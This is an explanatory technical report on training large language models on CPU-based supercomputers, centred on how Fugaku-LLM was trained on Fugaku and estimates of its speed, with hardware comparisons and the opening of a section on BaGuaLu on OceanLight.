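# Training large language models on CPU-based supercomputers

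## What are these machines, and what does training a language model ask of them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from those before it. Training one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which nearly every developer runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images that now include circuits for AI. A supercomputer is a cluster of thousands of computers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. Many of the largest supercomputers also get most of their speed from GPUs.

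A few supercomputers are based on central processing units (CPUs). Fugaku, in Kobe, Japan, was the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2020 and runs on the A64FX. OceanLight, in Wuxi, China, runs on the SW26010-Pro. LineShine, in Shenzhen, runs on the LX2. It entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at number one in June 2026 and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026).

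Researchers have trained large AI models on all three machines: Fugaku-LLM on Fugaku, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model called BaGuaLu on OceanLight, and a 6.3-billion-parameter model on LineShine. BaGuaLu could also scale to 174 trillion parameters, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The LineShine model compresses satellite images instead of writing text, but it uses the hardware in much the same way as a language model because both are transformers.

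### How a transformer learns

A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which updates each vector using information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector separately. Most of the computation in both parts consists of multiplying the vectors by large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Their entries make up nearly all of the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

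The search goes in steps, and a large run takes many thousands of them. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the layers and the model produces a probability for each possible next token at every position. The loss is a single number that measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. In the final stage, the update, an optimiser (usually Adam or a variant of it) shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

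Training software stacks the vectors of all the tokens in a batch into one matrix and multiplies it by the weight matrix, an operation called general matrix multiplication (GEMM). Multiplying one token's vector at a time would waste time, because the chip would fetch every weight from memory and use it only once. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so with larger matrices the chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches.

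Because of that property, processors come closest to their rated speed on GEMM. *Digital Transformation of Droplet/Aerosol Infection Risk Assessment Realized on "Fugaku"* (Ando, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that GEMM runs at over 90 percent of peak speed on the A64FX. The paper's own simulation of air and droplets reached only about 7 percent on that chip because it does far less arithmetic per number.

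### Where the factor of six comes from

Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

Take a single weight. In the forward pass, each token costs one multiplication by that weight and one addition to a running sum, so two operations. The backward pass has two GEMMs for each one in the forward pass. One of them carries the slopes back to the layer below and the other finds the slopes for the weights themselves, and each again costs two operations per weight per token. That makes six:

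training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. This would take under 17 hours at one exaFLOP/s, or 69 days at 10 petaFLOP/s. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the formula includes only the parameters used for each token (the active parameters).

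The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights. In a standard layer whose vectors have length d, the weight matrices hold about 12d² parameters and require 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Comparing the token with a text of s tokens takes about 4sd more. With vectors of length 5,120, the comparisons add about 7 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens, but for texts of 100,000 tokens they would require more operations than the rest of the layer. The comparisons are also matrix multiplications, so GEMM still accounts for nearly all the arithmetic.

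GEMMs can take a much smaller share of the running time than of the arithmetic. The steps between them, such as activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each number, need little arithmetic but can be slow on a chip with no circuit for them. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, ran neural networks inside a rocket-engine simulation on Fugaku and OceanLight. Before they tuned the code, one activation function common in transformers took 48 percent of the time on OceanLight and 57 percent on Fugaku. They replaced it with a lookup table.

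GPUs have a version of the same problem. In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing*, Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2021) expected a roughly sevenfold gain from the matrix circuits in NVIDIA's chips based on GEMM alone, but throughput only doubled when they trained an image-recognition network.

### Rated speed and real speed

Peak throughput is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy on every clock cycle. For the A64FX, this is 48 cores × 32 operations per core per cycle × 2 billion cycles per second, or 3.07 teraFLOP/s. This figure is for FP64, the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations usually need. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the rate, since twice as many fit into the same circuits, so the A64FX reaches 6.1 teraFLOP/s in FP32 and 12.3 in FP16. Neural networks tolerate 16-bit numbers well. Many training runs use BF16, a 16-bit format with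 less precision than FP32 but the same range, which keeps very small gradients from being rounded to zero.

Sustained throughput is the rate a machine achieves in a real run. Engineers compare runs using model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the machine's peak rate in the same number format. Suppose a machine with a peak of 100 petaFLOP/s trains a 10-billion-parameter model at 500,000 tokens per second. The mathematics requires 6 × 10^10 operations per token, or 3 × 10^16 operations per second (30 petaFLOP/s), so the MFU is 30 percent. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists values from 23 to 55 percent for language models on large GPU clusters.

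The MFU does not count repeated computation. Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and computing them again in the backward pass, which can add a third to the arithmetic.

The share of a machine's peak speed that a training run reaches depends on the number format in which the peak is measured. Fugaku's peak is 488 petaFLOP/s in FP64 and nearly 2,000 in FP16, so a run at 100 petaFLOP/s uses 20 percent of the machine by the first figure and 5 percent by the second. The TOP500 is a poor guide to training speed for a similar reason. It ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations in FP64 and spends nearly all its time in GEMM. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL, which *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts at roughly 80 percent of peak, far above the fraction any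 training run reaches.

Adding nodes causes further losses. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up from extra nodes divided by the ideal speed-up. One of its two kinds, weak scaling, enlarges the problem along with the machine so that each node keeps the same amount of work. Ando and colleagues report that a step of an older airflow code on Fugaku took 16 seconds on one node and 45 seconds on 512 nodes with about 512 times the work, an efficiency of 38 percent. They attribute the loss mainly to an uneven division of the work.

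Strong scaling splits a fixed problem across more nodes, which is usually harder because each node has less arithmetic to do between messages. Dongarra reports that a drug-screening program on 20,480 LineShine nodes had a weak-scaling efficiency of 80.9 percent and a strong-scaling efficiency of 65.8 percent. In training, weak scaling means using a larger batch at every step. Beyond some batch size, the model learns little more per step from a larger batch, so a good weak-scaling figure can overstate how much sooner a run would finish.

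### Dividing a model among thousands of nodes

The model also has to fit in memory. A typical run that uses the Adam optimiser and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers stores about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that Adam keeps. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 160 GB, plus space for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. A Fugaku node has 32 GB, so the work has to be divided among nodes. There are several ways to do this, and large runs combine them.

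Data parallelism gives every node, or group of nodes, a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. All the copies must make the same update at the end of a step, so the nodes add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each node sends about twice the size of the gradient, regardless of the number of nodes. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients, that is 4 GB per step. A Fugaku node can send at most 40.8 GB per second, so the exchange takes at least about a tenth of a second. Software can overlap much of the exchange with the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the chip is still computing the earlier ones.

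Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across processors. Each processor then has only part of every result, and the group has to combine the parts with an all-reduce of activations, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The next GEMM cannot start until the all-reduce finishes, so engineers confine tensor parallelism to processors connected by very fast links.

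Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of whole layers and assigns each stage to a different node. Network traffic is light because each stage only passes activations to the next one and gradients back. However, nodes sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With p stages and a batch split into m portions, the idle share of the time is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), or 18 percent for 8 stages and 32 portions. Splitting the batch into more portions reduces the idle share but also makes each GEMM smaller.

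Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models. It spreads the model's sub-networks, called experts, across the nodes, and a small routing network selects which experts process each token. Each node sends different tokens to many other nodes, in an all-to-all exchange, and then gets the results back. This happens in both the forward and backward passes of every layer that has experts. An all-to-all exchange strains the network between nodes more than the other communication patterns do, because most of the traffic goes to distant nodes and the load changes with the text.

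### The three processors beside a GPU

The table compares the three processors with Rubin, an NVIDIA GPU now in full production. Speeds and memory are per processor. The balance row shows the 16-bit peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth.

| | A64FX | SW26010-Pro | LX2 | Rubin (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Fugaku | OceanLight | LineShine | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 | 2026 |
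| Size of machine | 158,976 nodes, one chip each | at least 107,520 nodes, one chip each | 22,680 nodes, two chips each | 72 GPUs per rack; about 40,000 in a 100 MW site |
| Cores | 48 for computing | 6 control, 384 compute | 304 | no comparable count |
| FP64 peak, teraFLOP/s | 3.1 | 13.8 | 60.3 | 33 |
| FP32 peak, teraFLOP/s | 6.1 | 13.8 | 120.6 | 130 |
| 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | 12.3 | 55.3 | 240 | 4,000 |
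| Memory | 32 GB HBM2 | 96 GB DDR4 | 32 GB HBM and 256 GB DDR | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.0 | 0.3 | 4 (HBM) | 19.2 |
| Balance, FLOP per byte | 12 | 180 | 60 | 208 |
| Network | six-dimensional torus, 40.8 GB/s per node | fat tree, 16:3 oversubscribed | fat tree, 200 GB/s per node | 3 TB/s per GPU inside a rack, 0.45 TB/s beyond it |
| Power per chip | about 180 W, with its share of the machine | not disclosed | 690 W | 1,800 W |
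| Power of machine | 28 MW | not disclosed | 42 MW | 100 MW for 40,000 GPUs |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Guo and colleagues report 102,400 nodes for OceanLight, but *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes an experiment on 107,520. Guo and colleagues also give the chip's FP64 peak as 13.8 teraFLOP/s. The Next Platform gives a higher figure, 14.03 for both FP64 and FP32, probably because it includes the control cores. The same article gives no power figure for the chip.

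The power entries mix two kinds of measurement. Fugaku's 180 W is the whole machine's power divided by its number of nodes. Dividing LineShine's power the same way gives about 930 W per LX2, compared with the 690 W that Dongarra lists for the chip alone. Rubin's 1,800 W is what NVIDIA assumed for the performance projections in a June 2026 datasheet. That datasheet also listed a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but NVIDIA's current product page lists 19.2 TB/s.

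In FP64, the LX2 is nearly twice as fast as Rubin's ordinary FP64 circuits, but Rubin is almost 17 times as fast as the LX2 in 16-bit arithmetic. The LX2's designers built it for simulation as well as AI, while NVIDIA devoted most of Rubin's silicon to low-precision arithmetic. The full LineShine system has a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaFLOP/s, which 38 racks of Rubin would match.

HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked chips beside the processor and is several times faster than the DDR memory in ordinary computers. The LX2 has only 32 GB of HBM, which would hold a model of 2 billion parameters at the 16 bytes per parameter given above. A larger model has to be stored in DDR and moved into HBM in portions.

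The balance row shows how much arithmetic a chip must do on each byte it fetches to stay busy. A GEMM on n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers does about n/3 operations per byte if every number crosses the memory bus only once. At that rate, 36-by-36 matrices are large enough to keep an A64FX busy, while an SW26010-Pro needs matrices of about 540 by 540. The SW26010-Pro's designers eased this problem by letting the compute cores pass data directly to one another. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) reports a theoretical bandwidth of 460 GB/s for that path, compared with 307 GB/s for the path to main memory.

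The networks differ just as much. In Fugaku's torus, each node links only to its neighbours in a six-dimensional grid, so a message to a distant node passes through many others. This suits pipeline stages and simulations that divide space into cells better than it suits all-to-all communication. OceanLight connects its nodes in a fat tree, a hierarchy of switches in which 256 links from below share 48 links upwards. If every node sends data out of its group at once, each gets about 19 percent of its normal speed, which is awkward for expert parallelism. Inside a Rubin rack, each GPU has 3 TB/s to the other 71, although NVIDIA usually adds both directions together in such figures. A LineShine node, with two processors, has 0.2 TB/s.

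### What counts as a CPU

"CPU" here covers three designs that differ mainly in how much arithmetic a core does per instruction. Early processors were scalar, meaning that each instruction performed one operation on one pair of numbers. A vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and a matrix engine multiplies small blocks of matrices in one instruction. Doing the same arithmetic with fewer instructions takes less energy for fetching and decoding. On an Intel server chip, Domke and colleagues measured about 2.3 times as many matrix-multiplication (GEMM) operations per joule with vector instructions as without.

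The A64FX, which the research institute RIKEN and the company Fujitsu developed, has vector units but no matrix units. Its cores use the Arm instruction set, which most phones also use, with Arm's vector extension, SVE. Each 512-bit vector holds eight FP64 numbers. The 48 compute cores are identical and share one coherent view of memory, so a programmer can treat the chip as a very wide server processor with unusually fast memory. Few people would dispute Ando and colleagues' description of it as a general-purpose CPU.

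The SW26010-Pro is harder to classify because it resembles a small host processor and an accelerator on one chip. It has six groups of cores, each with one control core and a grid of 64 simple compute cores. The control core manages memory and hands out tasks, and the compute cores do nearly all the arithmetic. Each compute core has 256 KB of fast local memory that the programmer normally fills and empties by hand, although part of it can act as an automatic cache. *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) likens this memory to the shared memory in a GPU. The software reflects the chip's design. Guo and colleagues could use OpenMP, the standard way to program ordinary multi-core chips, on Fugaku and on a pilot system with LX2 chips, but they needed Sunway's own threading library on OceanLight.

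The LX2 goes back to identical Arm cores, 304 of them, and adds a matrix engine to each through Arm's matrix extension, SME. The engine computes outer products: it takes a column of eight FP64 numbers and a row of eight, multiplies every pair, and adds the 64 products to a block of running sums. A vector instruction produces only eight products from the same sixteen inputs. If a core completes one outer product per clock cycle, it does 128 operations per cycle, four times as many as an A64FX core, and the chip's FP64 peak implies a clock speed of about 1.55 GHz. SVE handles operations that don't fit the matrix form, such as the softmax function in attention, which turns scores into proportions. Dongarra sees the design as an alternative to attaching GPUs as external accelerators. He notes that the chip's manufacturer and manufacturing process are not public.

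From here on, "CPU-based" means that a machine has no host and no separate accelerator, which distinguishes these three machines from a GPU cluster. Their processors are general-purpose in that each can run an operating system and arbitrary programs without another chip controlling it. NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs cannot, and in its racks every two of them share a CPU named Vera. Domke and colleagues use "general-purpose" more broadly, applying it to NVIDIA's GPUs as well as server CPUs from Intel and IBM, but not to AI-only chips such as Google's TPU.

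The term "CPU-based supercomputer" covers a broad range of machines, and a fast training run on one of them is weak evidence about CPUs in general. Some ordinary server chips also have matrix engines, but Domke and colleagues estimate that IBM's Power10, one of the first such chips, has a 16-bit peak of 16.4 teraFLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the LX2's.

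## How was Fugaku-LLM trained, and how fast did the training run?

In May 2024, a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. The training data contained 380 billion tokens, according to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024). About 60 percent of it was Japanese, and the rest was English, mathematics and code.

### The project

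The Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech), Tohoku University, Fujitsu, and RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, began the work in May 2023. They had time on the machine from 24 May 2023 to 31 March 2024 under a scheme for national policy projects (Tokyo Tech, 2023). Nagoya University, the internet company CyberAgent and a startup called Kotoba Technologies joined in August 2023.

Rio Yokota of Tokyo Tech led the project, and his group worked on dividing the model among nodes. Kotoba moved the training software to Fugaku, RIKEN worked on communication, and Fujitsu tuned arithmetic and communication and ran the training. CyberAgent supplied data. Tohoku also collected data and chose the type of model, while Nagoya studied uses in generating 3D shapes.

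The main goal was a method for training language models on Fugaku that universities and companies could reuse. In October 2023 the team presented its progress to MEXT, Japan's science ministry. Its slides, MEXT's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), list the model as something to publish from the project's verification experiments. GPUs were also scarce at the time, and the partners presented the run as a gain for Japan's economic security because the A64FX is a Japanese processor. (Fujitsu designed it, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it.)

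At the time, most Japanese companies that built language models took an open model from abroad and continued training it on Japanese text. The Fugaku team trained its model from scratch, so it knew all the data used. Outsiders cannot inspect all of that data because CyberAgent's Japanese collection is proprietary. Fugaku-LLM's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists its architecture as GPT-2, an older design that OpenAI introduced in 2019.

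### Moving the software to the A64FX

The team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines NVIDIA's code for splitting a transformer across processors with Microsoft's code for saving memory and running pipelines. It runs on PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. On a GPU cluster, these programs use NVIDIA's libraries for arithmetic and for sending messages between processors. Those libraries do not run on an A64FX, so the team had to find or write a replacement for each one.

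Some of the replacements already existed. RIKEN and Fujitsu had agreed in 2019 to build deep-learning software for Fugaku, and in 2020 Intel's open-source library of neural-network operations, oneDNN, added a tool that generates machine code for the A64FX. In November 2021 Fugaku ranked first in one category of MLPerf HPC, a benchmark of AI training on supercomputers. The category measured how many copies of a cosmology network a machine could train per unit of time. By then, researchers had also trained a network of the kind used for images on 16,384 nodes, more than Fugaku-LLM later used. However, both were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a grid of data, and a library tuned for them does not necessarily suit a transformer.

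The A64FX comes close to its peak speed on GEMM only when the matrices are large and conveniently shaped, and many of a transformer's matrices are neither. Attention is split into parallel units called heads, each of which compares tokens using its own short vectors, so every head needs a separate small multiplication for each text in the batch. Tensor parallelism adds to the problem by cutting the large weight matrices into narrow strips. The team told the ministry that transformers needed a dedicated library to perform well, and the team rewrote the matrix routines for these cases.

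Tokyo Tech reported that this work made matrix multiplication six times as fast. The Japanese version of its announcement, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), applies the same factor more broadly, to the speed of computation in training. It cites as the basis for comparison an April 2024 paper on batch matrix multiplication from COOL Chips, a processor conference. Attention heads need batch multiplication, so the factor may apply to only some of the matrix products in the model.

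The whole training program sped up by less than the sixfold gain reported for matrix multiplication. According to the MEXT slides, it ran at 10 percent of theoretical peak in May 2023 and 25 percent in September, a 2.5-fold gain in four months. The team's target was 50 percent. If the sixfold gain had been the only cause, matrix multiplication would have taken 72 percent of the original running time. However, the sixfold figure appeared half a year later and may include further tuning.

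### The number format

The percentages depend on which peak the team used. Its calculations for the ministry use 6.76 teraFLOP/s per node, which is the A64FX's FP32 peak in boost mode, when the chip runs at 2.2 GHz instead of 2.0. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* presumes that the team used FP16 as much as possible, since this would double the peak, but offers no evidence.

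FP32 seems more likely. The A64FX does not support BF16, and with FP16 the software has to rescale very small gradients to keep them from rounding to zero. The chip's FP16 vector instructions also keep their running sums in FP16, which loses accuracy when a sum has thousands of terms, as in a large matrix multiplication. The matrix circuits in GPUs avoid this by adding up the products of 16-bit numbers in FP32.

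If the run used FP32, 25 percent of peak is only 12.5 percent of the chip's FP16 peak. MFU figures for GPU runs are normally based on the 16-bit peak, so 12.5 percent is the fairer measure of how much of the chip's AI capacity the run used.

### Dividing the model among 13,824 nodes

At 16 bytes per parameter, the model and its optimiser data take 208 GB. The total is the same in pure FP32, with 4 bytes each for the parameter, its gradient and Adam's two averages. A Fugaku node has 32 GB of memory, so one copy of the model requires at least seven nodes, and more to hold the activations.

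The team could in principle have given each small group of nodes its own copy of the model, but the batch would have been too large. If eight nodes formed an eight-stage pipeline holding one copy, there would be 1,728 copies. To limit idle time in the pipeline to 18 percent, each copy would have to process 32 portions per step. With one text of 2,048 tokens per portion, the whole batch would be 113 million tokens, and training would go through all the data in about 3,400 steps. Models of this size usually train with batches of a few million tokens.

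The team therefore combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, relying heavily on the last two to limit the number of copies. Neither of the 2024 announcements gives the exact split. For example, eight pipeline stages with 32 nodes sharing the layers of each stage would use 256 nodes per copy. There would then be 54 copies and, with the same 32 portions, a batch of 3.5 million tokens.

Tensor parallelism adds communication between nodes. In a layer whose vectors have length 5,120, a usual size for a 13-billion-parameter model, the forward and backward passes take about 1.9 billion operations per token, or 59 million on each of the 32 nodes. At half its FP32 peak, a node does this in 17 microseconds. Each node also takes part in four all-reduces, in which it sends a total of about 159 KB per token. A single network link on Fugaku carries 6.8 GB per second, so sending this data over one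 link takes 23 microseconds, longer than the arithmetic.

Fugaku's network, Tofu interconnect D (Tofu-D), has six such links per node that can work at the same time. Software has to make use of them because each link is only 36 percent faster than on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, while arithmetic speed increased far more (Fujitsu, 2020). The old algorithms for collective communication (exchanges such as all-reduce, which involve a whole group of nodes) would have slowed the new processors down. Fujitsu therefore reworked five of the standard ones to use six links at once, where the K computer could use four.

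For the language model, the team optimized all-reduce further. In the ordinary ring method, the nodes form a circle and cut their data into pieces. Each node passes a piece to the next, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After one trip round the ring, each piece has been fully summed on one node, and a second trip distributes the sums to all the nodes. On a torus, the method is efficient only if neighbours in the ring are also neighbours in the machine, since messages that travel further compete with other nodes' traffic.

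Nakamura, Saji and colleagues (2024), in *富岳上の大規模機械学習におけるAll-reduce通信の高速化*, developed a ring all-reduce that uses only links between direct neighbours on Fugaku and sends data in both directions at once. In the example above, using both directions would cut the time for sending the data from 23 microseconds to 12. They then replaced some of the all-reduces in the language-model code with their version and timed the result.

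Tokyo Tech's Japanese announcement cites this paper for its claim that communication became three times as fast. The baseline is probably Fugaku's previous all-reduce rather than the paper's method, although the announcement says "compared with" the paper. Yokota co-wrote the paper, and elsewhere the announcement compares the new speeds with "existing technology". The factor of three applies only to communication. For example, if all-reduces had taken 30 percent of each step without overlapping any arithmetic, tripling their speed would have shortened the step by 20 percent.

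### How long the run took

The formula from the previous section gives a training compute of 6 × 13 billion × 380 billion, or about 3.0 × 10^22 operations. The 13,824 nodes have a combined FP32 peak of 85 petaFLOP/s at the normal clock speed and 93 in boost mode, so the minimum training time would be about four days in FP32 and about two days in FP16.

The team appears not to have published the run's actual duration, node-hours or sustained speed, but the utilisation figures it gave the ministry allow an estimate. The table applies those figures to the boost-mode FP32 peak.

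| Share of FP32 peak | Sustained speed, petaFLOP/s | Duration, days | Node-hours, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 93 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% (the team's target) | 47 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 25% (September 2023) | 23 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 10% (May 2023) | 9 | 37 | 12.2 |

The best guess is that training took about two weeks of computing. The team used the same correction in its own planning. It told the ministry that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take all of Fugaku 3.3 days at theoretical peak, and multiplied this by four to allow for real performance.

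The true figure could be higher or lower. The slides do not give the model size or number of nodes for the 25 percent, and programs usually lose efficiency on more nodes. But the team told the ministry that its training speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes, which it attributed to the fast network. The team also had months left for tuning after September. Failed nodes, restarts and waiting for the machine would add calendar time without adding computation.

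The project's dates set a looser lower limit on the training speed. CyberAgent, which supplied much of the data, joined on 15 August 2023, and the team's access to Fugaku was due to end on 31 March 2024. A run lasting all 230 days would have averaged 1.5 petaFLOP/s, or 1.6 percent of the FP32 peak. The actual run was almost certainly much faster.

Training Fugaku-LLM used only 8.7 percent of Fugaku's nodes. The Next Platform infers that the whole machine could train a model of about 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens, but this calculation multiplies both parameters and tokens by 11.5. The compute would therefore grow about 132-fold, while the number of nodes would grow only 11.5-fold. At 25 percent of the FP32 peak, the larger run would take all of Fugaku about 170 days, even with no scaling losses.

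### A model of the same size on 96 GPUs

A second Japanese group trained a model of the same size on GPUs in 2023, which allows an unusually close comparison. *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters*, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), describes the run. The group, hosted by NII, has over 500 researchers and engineers. It used 12 nodes with 96 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which were introduced in 2020, and trained on about 300 billion tokens, of which 145 billion were Japanese, 145 billion English and the rest program code. The group also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and Yokota also advised it on parallel computation.

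| | Fugaku-LLM | LLM-jp-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens | 380 billion | about 300 billion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 3.0 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Processors | 13,824 A64FX | 96 A100 |
| Combined peak, petaFLOP/s | 93 (FP32) | 30 (BF16) |
| Estimated duration, days | 15 at 25% of peak | 16 to 39 at 55% to 23% of peak |

NII does not give the length of its run either. The estimate in the table uses the MFU range that Zhang and colleagues list for language models on large GPU clusters. This estimate is consistent with the MEXT slides, which show a planned allocation of 128 A100s for 60 days for the study group.

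Both runs probably took a few weeks. Fugaku did about 27 percent more arithmetic but used 144 processors for every GPU in the other run. An A100 has a BF16 peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, equal to the FP32 peak of 46 A64FX chips. Under the table's assumptions, one A100 matched the sustained speed of roughly 40 to 100 Fugaku nodes, so the 13,824 nodes matched roughly 140 to 330 A100s. Companies were already training on far larger clusters at the time, and the team's slides put OpenAI's at 25,000 GPUs.

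The GPU group also had much less to build, because it could run DeepSpeed on the hardware Microsoft had written it for. It began building the model in July 2023 and released it that autumn. The Fugaku team took a year from the project's launch to the model's release, though it had set out to develop training methods as well as a model.

### How good the model was

The team tested Fugaku-LLM on the Japanese MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories. Another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Fugaku-LLM scored 5.5 on average and 9.18 in the humanities and social sciences. According to Tokyo Tech, the average was the highest among open models made in Japan and trained on their developers' own data.

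That ranking leaves out most Japanese models, which were built on foreign ones. Those models benefited from their original developers' much larger computing budgets, and the announcement does not compare Fugaku-LLM with them. The 9.18 is also less reliable than the average, because each category has only ten questions.

The score is still useful evidence about the training run, because a serious numerical fault in the ported software, such as gradients rounding to zero or nodes falling out of sync, would have left a model that could not hold a conversation. Fugaku-LLM worked well enough for its makers to release it for commercial use, and the American chip company SambaNova soon added it to its collection of models.

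The score cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the data. A GPU cluster that ran the same program on the same tokens should produce a model of about the same quality, apart from small rounding differences. A comparison with LLM-jp-13B does not test this, because that model was trained on different data and its developers described its performance only as comparable to earlier Japanese models.

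### What Fugaku has trained since

Nobody seems to have trained a larger language model on Fugaku since Fugaku-LLM. Researchers have continued to train transformers on it for science, but these can be tiny. *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents QChem-Trainer, which uses a transformer to find the lowest-energy state of a molecule's electrons. The network has eight layers and vectors of length 64, which makes about 400,000 parameters, a thirty-thousandth as many as Fugaku-LLM.

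The network works somewhat like a language model. It fills the molecule's orbitals (the places electrons can occupy) one after another, choosing each time among four options: empty, one spin-up electron, one spin-down electron, or both. The program trains the network without text, by sampling many complete arrangements from it, calculating the energy of each, and adjusting the parameters to lower the average. For three small molecules, the results matched the exact solution to within 0.0002 hartree, the standard unit of energy in this field.

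Xu and colleagues' program trained 1.8 to 8.4 times as fast as their baseline, depending on the molecule. They ran it on up to 1,536 nodes with a parallel efficiency of up to 95.8 percent. This was a test of weak scaling, because every node had 4,000 samples regardless of the number of nodes, although they describe it as strong scaling in their conclusion. We can't infer much about language models from this efficiency, because the main bottleneck is calculating the energies, which each node can do for its own samples without waiting for the others. The network is also small enough to fit on each node, so the program avoids the tensor-parallel exchanges that made training Fugaku-LLM difficult.

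Yokota's group has since trained language models on GPUs as part of the Swallow Project, which adapts open models such as Meta's Llama to Japanese and used NVIDIA H100 GPUs for its 2025 versions. *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum FugakuNEXT* (Matsuoka, 2025) describes Fugaku's successor, due to enter service in 2030, as a machine with Fujitsu CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs.

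## What did the 174-trillion-parameter runs on Sunway achieve?

In April 2022, researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions presented BaGuaLu, a system for training very large transformers on OceanLight. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 of the machine's nodes, at 1.002 exaFLOP/s. They also showed that OceanLight could hold a model with 174 trillion parameters, and compared this figure to the number of synapses in a human brain. Neither run seems to have produced a usable model.

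BaGuaLu is the name of the software, although the South China Morning Post, which translates it as "alchemist's pot", used it for the model. The software had to run fast on an unusual chip and divide a model among nodes whose network is slower over long distances.

### The machine

China did not enter OceanLight in the TOP500 when the machine came into use, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from research papers. These give different sizes for the machine, and Lockwood's *New Sunway* lists three node counts, from 107,136 to 107,520. The highest would fill exactly 105 cabinets of 1,024 nodes, the cabinet size of OceanLight's predecessor, TaihuLight. BaGuaLu used 96,000 nodes, with 37.44 million cores, which is about 90 percent of the machine by any of these counts.

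Each node has one SW26010-Pro processor, whose six core groups communicate over a ring. Each group has 64 compute cores in an 8-by-8 grid and its own 16 GB of DDR4 memory, which it reads at 51.2 GB/s. The compute cores run at 2.25 GHz, and their 512-bit vector units let each do 16 FP64 operations per cycle, so the chip's 384 compute cores have a combined FP64 peak of 13.8 teraFLOP/s. The 16-bit peak is four times as high, and Lockwood lists it for FP16 and also for BF16, which the A64FX lacks.

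Programmers move data on this chip in two ways. Direct memory access (DMA) copies a block of data between main memory and a compute core's 256 KB of local memory, and the core can keep calculating during the copy. Remote memory access (RMA) copies data from one core's local memory to another's. On TaihuLight's chip, a core could exchange data directly only with cores in its own row or column of the grid, and only through registers, the small storage slots inside a core. *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* describes RMA as the replacement for this register exchange.

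A matrix multiplication (GEMM) on one core group shows why RMA matters. Suppose each core calculates a 128-by-128 block of the result, keeps the running sums in its local memory, and fetches all its 16-bit inputs from main memory. It then does 64 operations per byte fetched. The chip needs about 180 to run at its peak speed, so it would reach little more than a third of that speed. If the cores instead fetch each input once and use RMA to pass it along the rows and columns of the grid, eight cores use every byte, which raises the ratio to 512 operations per byte.

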